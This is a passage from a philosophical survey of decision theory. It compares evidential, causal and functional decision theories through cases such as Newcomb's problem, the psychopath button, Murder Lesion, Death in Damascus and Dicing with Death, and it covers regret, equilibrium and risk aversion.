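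The restriction refers to time, not causes, but a follower of EDT will ask why time should matter. In both cases the evidence is correlated with the act, and the original preference depended on that correlation. The obvious reason to treat the cases differently is that buying a ticket helps Mary to win, while taking one box does nothing to fill it. That is a good reason for someone who already accepts CDT, but a follower of EDT would not accept it.

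Robert Williams raises a related difficulty in *Regrets?* (2009). If you should listen to a better-informed friend about what to desire, you should presumably also listen to him about what to hope for. But hope can rationally violate the principle. Suppose you faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and have forgotten what you did. You hope that you took one box, since you would then expect to find more money in the bank. At breakfast somebody will tell you what the boxes contained, and whatever you hear, you will then hope that you took both. Williams sees nothing wrong with this. He accepts that a different attitude, the one CDT describes, satisfies the principle, but he asks why that attitude has to be the one that guides action.

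Schwarz has since defended a modified form of the friend argument. In *Preference Reflection* (2021) he proposes that if you would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. He concedes that this is false if preferring A means that A would be better news, but finds it highly plausible if it means that A is the better thing to choose. Ahmed offers a counterexample. A soldier can spend his money on drink or on armour, which would greatly improve his chance of surviving tomorrow's battle. He should buy the armour. But Ahmed thinks that if a time-traveller first told the soldier whether he would live or die, the armour would be a waste of money either way. Schwarz replies that a soldier who knows he will die, and has decided against armour, should think it quite likely that he will die from a blow that armour would have stopped. Schwarz suspects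 that people will divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem, and if so it cannot settle anything. The same seems true of Arntzenius's argument. With the restriction, the lottery is no longer a counterexample to his principle, but the principle gives a follower of EDT little reason to change her mind.

Arntzenius also answers an argument that followers of EDT often use against CDT, which is that they foreseeably leave Newcomb's problem richer. He describes a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, EDT favours the Red Sox, since $2 is better than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, it favours them again, since losing $1 is better than losing $2.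 So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents, while a follower of CDT always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. For the first objection, Ahmed and Price draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation is coherent. Ahmed also argues that what counts is what a bettor can foresee on her own evidence, and once she knows she will win, the Red Sox bet has the better expected return. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), objects that judging returns in this way assumes EDT, though he admits that his own preference for comparing people who face the same boxes has no neutral justification either. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a signalling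 game in which EDT earns an average of 42 and a causal theory of Dmitri Gallow's earns 127. He takes this to show that followers of EDT cannot consistently use the argument from riches. (By his account Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT at the decisive step of that game, so it would earn 42 as well.)

### Johnny satisfies the principle and still has regrets

Even someone who accepts Weak Desire Reflection does not yet have an objection to CDT. Johnny's opening credences imply a credence of 1/90 that he will push the button. Once he has made up his mind, he will value pushing at −89 if he has decided to push and at 10 if he has decided not to. The value he expects it to have later is therefore

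1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9

which is exactly what pushing is worth to him now. Not pushing is worth 0 throughout. This is what the general proof predicts, because his decision is simply more evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and that was settled before he acts. So Johnny satisfies the weak principle even though he will regret whatever he decides.

The principle allows this because it concerns an average over the decisions he might make, while Piaf's maxim concerns each decision separately. The example of a better-informed friend does not justify moving from one to the other. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who has looked in the boxes gives Mary the same advice whatever he saw. But a friend who knew only what Johnny was going to decide would always tell him to do the opposite, and Johnny cannot use that to work out what to do.

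Arntzenius describes Desire Reflection as an instance of Piaf's maxim. That may be right, but an argument for Desire Reflection is not an argument for the whole maxim, and he gives no separate argument for the part that CDT violates. His objection to CDT therefore depends on how plausible the maxim is on its own.

### Joyce and the Murder Lesion

Joyce thinks a rational person may do something she knows she will regret, and he argues for this with his own version of Egan's Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at Alfred, a despot, and you care only about whether shooting would make life in your country better. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens people's resolve but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten of those with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss, and a miss would enrage Alfred. Only one in ten of those without the lesion can bring themselves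 to shoot, and they always hit.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Your credence that you have the lesion starts at 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan takes CDT to recommend shooting on this basis. Joyce distinguishes two rules that this reading conflates. The first is that you should always evaluate your acts using your present credences. The second, which he calls Full Information, is that you should act on an evaluation only if it accounts for all the freely available evidence about what your acts are likely to cause.

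The figure of 2 fails the second rule because it is evidence you have not yet used. Your initial credence that you will shoot is only 0.24. When you notice that shooting looks better than refraining, you should become more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. Shooting is worth 10 − 40 × Cr(lesion), which falls to 0 when your credence in the lesion reaches 0.25. Until then, the calculation keeps giving you new evidence. If your credences conditional on each act stay fixed, your credence that you will shoot will have risen to about 0.32 by that point.

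Joyce adds a variant in which the value of shooting gives you no evidence about the lesion. A chance device in your brain produces the lesion 20% of the time at the moment of choice, whatever you are inclined to do. You should then shoot, just as you should if you had no lesion but your gun misfired 20% of the time. So CDT recommends shooting outright only in versions where that seems to be the right answer. In the original version, both acts are worth 0 once you have used all your evidence, and Joyce concludes that you may shoot, refrain or toss a coin.

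Many people will still feel that shooting is wrong. Joyce suspects that they treat refraining as a safe default and shooting as a gamble, which tends to make people more cautious than their own beliefs and desires justify. He suggests imagining instead that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. At least some people then become less comfortable with refraining.

### Two ways to avoid regret

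The objection from regret remains. If you decide to shoot, your credence in the lesion goes up to 2/3 and you will wish you had refrained. Joyce distinguishes two rules that might forbid this:

1. You must not choose an act if you know that you will later have more relevant evidence and will then think another act better.
2. You must not choose an act if what you know about your later evaluations makes its expected value lower than another act's now.

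He accepts only the second. It explains the ordinary cases in which foreseen regret is a good reason to hold back. Suppose you are about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot pepper, and an expert warns you that you will deeply regret it. You learn something about the pepper from the warning, so eating it now looks worse than leaving it alone. In the Murder Lesion, knowing that you would regret shooting doesn't make shooting look worse than refraining, because the present value of shooting already takes that possibility into account. In equilibrium, shooting is worth about −16.7 if you suppose that you decide to shoot and about 7.9 if you suppose that you decide to refrain. Weighted by your credences of 0.32 and 0.68 in those decisions, these values average to 0. Joyce argues that marking shooting down again because you would regret it counts the same consideration twice.

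He also asks how likely it is that the regret would be warranted, meaning that it would still be appropriate if you knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. Regret about shooting is warranted only if you have the lesion, and regret about refraining only if you don't. In equilibrium, your credence that regret would be warranted is therefore 25% for shooting and 75% for refraining. A shooter with the lesion loses 30, while a refrainer without it misses out on only 10, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way and the higher chance of warranted regret about refraining does not favour shooting.

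A defender of the maxim could object to the 25%. You can work out beforehand that, given that you decide to shoot, the probability that your regret is warranted is 2/3. Joyce's answer has to be that your choice doesn't affect whether you have the lesion, so you should compare both acts using the credence you have before choosing. Causal decision theorists take both boxes for the same reason, so they can hardly reject it here. But Joyce's defence then works only for people who already find that reasoning convincing.

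Avoiding regret can also be a poor guide. Joyce discusses an example of Anil Gupta's in which a person can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to smoke cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars, but both would do far worse not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse if they smoked. Not smoking is therefore the only choice the person would not regret. Yet if she has a strong urge to smoke, she should think that abstaining would be terrible for her, and it would be crazy to abstain just to avoid a small regret. Arntzenius need not tell her to abstain, since being undecided between cigars and cigarettes can also be an equilibrium. But the example counts against the claim that a rational choice must be one she would not regret.

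Joyce lists three disagreements with Arntzenius:

- Arntzenius thinks unstable problems show that CDT is unsatisfactory. Joyce thinks CDT answers them correctly by permitting either act.
- Arntzenius adds a requirement of equilibrium to CDT. Joyce thinks the theory already contains one, because it tells people to use all their evidence about what their acts will cause.
- Arntzenius adopts a maxim against foreseeable regret. Joyce thinks that regret matters only through its effect on causal utility, and that maximizing causal utility should win whenever the two conflict.

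On the third point, Joyce says Arntzenius interprets Weak Desire Reflection as the first, stronger rule against regret. This is slightly unfair, since Arntzenius accuses CDT of violating Piaf's maxim, not the weak principle, in Johnny's case. But Joyce is right that the weak principle supports only the second rule, and Johnny's figures confirm this.

### Armendt's unadorned theory

Armendt thinks that even Joyce adds too much to causal decision theory. In what Armendt calls unadorned causal decision theory, the right act at any moment is the one with the highest causal utility given all your beliefs at that moment. If you stop deliberating before equilibrium because you get tired, have other things to do or run out of time, you should do what then looks best. You need not first work out what you would have believed in equilibrium. Full Information gives no guidance when further deliberation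 takes time, effort or other resources, as it nearly always does in practice. Armendt also doubts that people could find the equilibrium credences except in very simple problems.

Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret. In an unstable problem no definite act is immune from it, so Armendt does not think that foreseeing regret counts against an act. He sees no great tension between the three accounts when the agent loses nothing by deliberating and continues for long enough, because all of them then lead to the same equilibrium. They differ when deliberation is cut short. Suppose the man in Damascus has to leave at once, and his credence that Damascus is in the book is still 0.6 after he has taken account of everything he believes. Armendt would say that he should go to Aleppo. Joyce could accept this if the man would lose his chance to escape by thinking longer. Arntzenius holds that an ideally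 rational man would already have been in equilibrium.

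## What the agent should do once in equilibrium

In equilibrium the man in Damascus is evenly divided between the two cities, but he still has to be in one of them tomorrow, and Arntzenius does not tell him which. Arntzenius tentatively takes a mixed decision to be nothing more than the agent's final credences, so his theory evaluates only those credences. It neither ranks acts nor picks out the rational ones. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least", and that he is not completely happy about using mixed decisions. He uses them because they offer a natural solution to decision instability and connect individual choice with game theory.

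A more natural reading is that a mixed decision is a decision to do certain acts with certain probabilities. Johnny might hand his choice to a chance device set to push the button with a probability of about 0.1. Arntzenius rejects this reading for two reasons. People hardly ever have such a device available, and they don't have one in their brains. And if Johnny did have one, he would face a different decision problem, because each of the device's uncountably many settings would be another act.

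But Johnny will eventually either push the button or not. If he finds himself pushing it, he will become confident that he is a psychopath and wish he were doing otherwise. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, considers this a serious objection to which Arntzenius has no adequate answer. Arntzenius can say that Johnny does not regret his decision, since the decision was only a set of credences. But if so, Piaf's maxim protects Johnny from regret much less than it seemed to.

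### Picking an act

Joyce accepts the same equilibrium but goes on to say what the agent may do. Any act that has positive probability in equilibrium is permissible, and so is any random mixture of such acts, because they all have the same causal utility. The man may therefore go to either city, and Johnny may push the button. Harper is stricter and allows only the mixture that matches the equilibrium credences, so the man in effect turns himself into a chance device.

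It is not obvious how anyone could use Joyce's permission. If the man picks Aleppo and notices that he is on his way, his credence that he will go there rises above one half and Damascus looks better. According to Plommer, either the man keeps his equilibrium credences until it is too late to turn back, which is hard to believe when he is already travelling, or he carries on even though he now thinks he is making the worse choice.

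Schwarz objects to Arntzenius's silence about acts. He wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, and to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. Arntzenius could add that the agent does an act whenever she ends up certain that she will do it. Mary would then take both boxes, but Johnny and the man in Damascus would still have no instructions. This gap is serious because Arntzenius designed the theory to solve their decision problems.

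Ahmed makes a different objection in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In equilibrium, Johnny is about 90% confident that he won't push, even though he is indifferent between pushing and not pushing. Ahmed asks how Johnny could be so confident unless he has given up his agency.

Schwarz gives two replies in *CDT for reflective agents*. Someone choosing between two equally appealing stacks of hay can resolve to take one, and she will then be confident that she will take it, although she is still indifferent. This shows that confidence and indifference are compatible, but she is confident because she has made up her mind. Johnny has not made up his mind, and if he did, he would stop being indifferent.

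Schwarz's other reply fits Johnny better. Since Johnny cannot rationally decide on either act, some other process in his cognitive system has to determine what he does, and from his point of view the result is a matter of chance. He fully controls whether he is decided or undecided, but he has only probabilistic control over which act he performs. Schwarz calls this "reduced agency", which concedes part of Ahmed's point. Johnny's credence of 0.1 can then be about the chance that this process will make him push. Arntzenius cannot easily use this reply, because the process looks very much like the chance device in the brain that he says people lack.

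### Dicing with Death

Ahmed presents a harder case in his 2014 article *Dicing with Death*. A merchant offers the man a fair coin that will send him to Aleppo if it lands heads and keep him in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. Suppose the coin costs 1 and the trip to Aleppo is free, with survival again worth 10 and death worth 0.

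| | Damascus is in the book | Aleppo is in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 4 | 4 |

If the man's credence that Damascus is in the book is *q*, then going to Aleppo is worth 10*q* and staying in Damascus is worth 10 − 10*q*. These values add up to 10, so the better city is always worth at least 5. The coin is worth 4 whatever he believes, so CDT never recommends buying it. In equilibrium he is evenly divided between the cities and certain that he will not buy the coin.

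Yet people who buy the coin survive half the time, while people who decide on a city survive one time in ten if the book is right 90% of the time. EDT values the coin at 4 and each city at 1, and a follower of EDT would pay any fee below 4. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously buy the coin and concludes that CDT is false.

Schwarz defends CDT in a 2017 blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. If the man remains undecided, something must eventually settle where he goes, and it matters whether Death can foresee the result. If Death is never wrong about what he can foresee, the average payoffs are as follows.

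| What Death can foresee besides firm decisions | Undecided follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

So the coin helps only if Death can predict how the agent's indecision will end but not how the coin will land. But Ahmed assumes this, and he needs only one counterexample.

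For that version, Schwarz tries to weaken the intuition by supposing that the man must give up his arms to toss the coin. If the man is fairly sure that he will toss it, he has no reason to think that Death is in one city rather than the other. He could then go straight to Aleppo with a fair chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because both cities are clearly bad choices and people assume that one of the three options must be rational, an assumption he doubts.

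Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, points out that a man who can randomize in his head has no reason to pay a merchant a penny for a coin toss. Ahmed must therefore assume that Death can predict how the man would break the tie himself, and Lu doubts that anything could explain this power. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation. Or Death might simulate his deliberation, but Lu argues that even a perfect simulation would only reach the same even split. This second argument is inconclusive, since the outcome looks random to the man because he cannot observe whatever settles it, and perhaps Death can.

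Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. The first watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. If the kicker has a gadget that randomizes her shot but leaves her with a small scar, she should use it against him. The second chooses his side when she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget is pointless against him, and that people want to buy the coin only because they imagine Death as still watching, like the first goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots and only half of the randomized ones, anybody who would buy the coin will want the gadget too, so the comparison does not settle the dispute. Lu concedes that followers of CDT will fare badly if the case is coherent and they cannot randomize for themselves, but blames their unlucky situation.

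### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin. In their version survival is worth $1,000, so on CDT the better city is worth at least $500 and a $1 coin is worth $499. They use the case to argue for functional decision theory (FDT), on which one should choose whichever output of one's decision procedure would have the best results, given that accurate predictions of that output would change with it. If the man's procedure sends him straight to either city, Death will be there, so on FDT each city is worth nothing and the coin is worth $499.

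Their next example has no coin. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, and Death perfectly predicts which he will do. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him. Climbing is therefore worth $500 if Death is there and −$1 if not. Going to Aleppo is better than climbing, wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT recommends the climb. A follower of FDT climbs, because she expects $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. No account of indecision can make CDT recommend climbing, but its defenders may not want it to. They take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, that doing so is better whatever was predicted, whereas FDT recommends taking one.

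Soares and Levinstein also think FDT gives a simple reason not to push the psychopath button. On their favoured reading, a psychopath is just someone disposed to make certain kinds of decisions, so if Johnny's procedure made him push, he would be a psychopath. This reason would not apply if psychopathy affected his actions without depending on how he reasons. For one such version of Murder Lesion, they calculate that FDT recommends shooting. They admit that FDT also needs a theory of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and another of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, but they offer neither.

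### When Death foresees how indecision ends

Ahmed's version creates a further problem for deliberational theories, even without the coin. Suppose Death always foresees where the man will end up, whether he decides on a city or remains undecided. If the man is evenly divided, he can be certain that he will die, so Schwarz argues that his indecision is worth 0. But he doesn't know where Death is waiting, so going straight to either city is worth 5. He therefore prefers going to either city over remaining undecided. Since neither city is ratifiable either, Schwarz concludes that the problem has no equilibrium. Skyrms's proof that an equilibrium always exists assumes that indecision is worth the average value of the acts, which would be 5 here.

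In a comment on Schwarz's post, Dmitri Gallow replies that defenders of deliberational CDT should not treat indecision as an option. If they added it to the table as an option, with a value of 0 wherever Death is, there would still be an equilibrium with credence 0 in indecision and one half in each city. But that equilibrium is itself the state of indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow avoids the contradiction by leaving indecision out of the options, though he counts the difference this makes as a reason to be unhappy with the theory. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but insists that anyone who recommends it as the solution to a problem must take its disadvantages into account.

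The disadvantages of staying undecided are plain in another of Schwarz's variants. Death is right about firm decisions only 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision ends. The man has a 40% chance of survival if he decides on a city and no chance if he stays undecided. If he decides on Aleppo, he will think that Damascus would have given him a 60% chance, but he knows that he would have thought the same about Aleppo had he decided on Damascus. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should choose a city anyway, and that it doesn't matter which, but he is not sure. Perhaps every choice is irrational in such a case, or decision theory doesn't cover it, or it is indeterminate what the man may do.

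There may be a further rule for choosing among states that are not equilibria. In his 2017 post, Schwarz suggests ranking them by how much each is worth to someone in it, which puts deciding to toss the coin first in Ahmed's case. This result should satisfy Ahmed, since EDT also recommends the coin.

Arntzenius might hope to avoid all this because for him indecision is only a matter of credence, and no process resolves it. Schwarz answers with Death's sister, who kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what he will do. If Death is right 60% of the time, the man would do better to commit to one of the cities. Arntzenius could exclude a sister who reacts to the slightest doubt, because his existence proof does not cover abrupt responses. But suppose her chance of striking rises smoothly from 0 when the man is certain to 1 when he is evenly divided. The two cities are still equally good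 only at an even split, where both are worth 0. Arntzenius's theory would then require the man to divide his credence evenly, which guarantees his death.

### Plommer on the value of a mixed decision

Plommer argues that Arntzenius makes a general mistake about what mixed decisions are worth, and illustrates it with a bet. You are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. Your friend proposes that you bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. The average value of the two bets is 0, but you are certain to lose $100. Averaging fails because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and whether you win it.

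The same thing happens when a predictor foresees the act that results from a mixed decision. With a book that is right 90% of the time about where the man ends up, each city is worth 5 to him at the even split. But wherever he goes he has one chance in ten of surviving, so leaving the matter unsettled is worth only 1. In general, each act has to enter the average at the value it has given that the agent actually does it. For Johnny in equilibrium, that gives

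10/99 × (−89) + 89/99 × 0 = −8.99

while pushing for certain and refraining for certain are both worth 0. He would rather do either than go through with the mixture. Plommer proves that when an agent has two acts and neither is ratifiable, no mixture of them is ratifiable either, as long as her credences about her situation given each act stay fixed.

The result does not apply if the predictor can foresee only the probabilities in a mixed decision, not the resulting act. The ordinary average is then correct, and Plommer accepts that mixed decisions solve the problem. Johnny's case, as described, is different because his pushing must be evidence that he is a psychopath even if it results from a mental dice roll, however implausible it seems that a roll could reveal this.

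Plommer nevertheless thinks that Arntzenius is right about the credences. A person who believes that she maximizes causal utility cannot consistently expect to do something she considers worse, so she has to become indifferent. This is Joyce's reason for the equilibrium, and it does not depend on regret. Plommer also accepts Joyce's view that the agent may choose either act, but not that she may choose a mixture. Since she has no ratifiable decision, ratifiability cannot be a requirement on rational choice.

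Arntzenius has a partial defence, because he never offers Johnny a mixed act and so does not need to value one. But he does compare acts with the status quo. If the value of the man's status quo is really 1, both cities have a higher expected utility than that, and Arntzenius's rule requires him to raise the sum of his credences in them, which is already 1 and cannot rise. To keep the equilibrium, Arntzenius has to treat the status quo only as a way to compare acts with one another, and not as a measure of how well off the undecided man is.

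### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that some of the discomfort with CDT's advice comes from risk aversion. Solomon uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which an act's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

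This makes the most difference when there is a safe option. In Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater case, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if he predicted that she would take A, $100 in A if he predicted that she would take B, and $50 in each if he predicted that she would take the envelope. Whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, so ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope. With squared probabilities and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Solomon finds an equilibrium with a credence of about 0.85 in taking the envelope and 0.07 in taking each box. What she should do still depends on how we interpret these credences. If they are the chances with which she will act, she will usually take the envelope, but if she may pick any act that has positive credence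 in equilibrium, taking a box is equally permissible.

In Solomon's version of the psychopath button, pressing is worth −1,000 to Paul if he is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. Without risk aversion, he ends up with a credence of about 0.05 that he will press. If he is risk-averse and weights outcomes by squared probabilities, he ends up certain that he won't press, because pressing is worth −7.25 even when he is certain he won't. This result depends on the 5% chance that he is a psychopath even if he doesn't press. Arntzenius's Johnny is certain he isn't a psychopath if he refrains, so the same weighting only reduces his equilibrium credence in pushing from about 0.101 to about 0.052.

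Risk aversion does not lead a follower of CDT to buy the coin in Dicing with Death. Solomon ignores the merchant's fee and finds that a risk-averse man should be indifferent between the coin and the cities when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, since each option then gives him the same probability of the same outcomes. If Death is in the city he would have chosen, the coin cuts his chance of dying from 1 to 0.5, but if Death is in the other one, it raises that chance from 0 to 0.5. With the fee of 1 included and probabilities squared to represent risk aversion, the better city is worth at least 2.5 and the coin 1.5.
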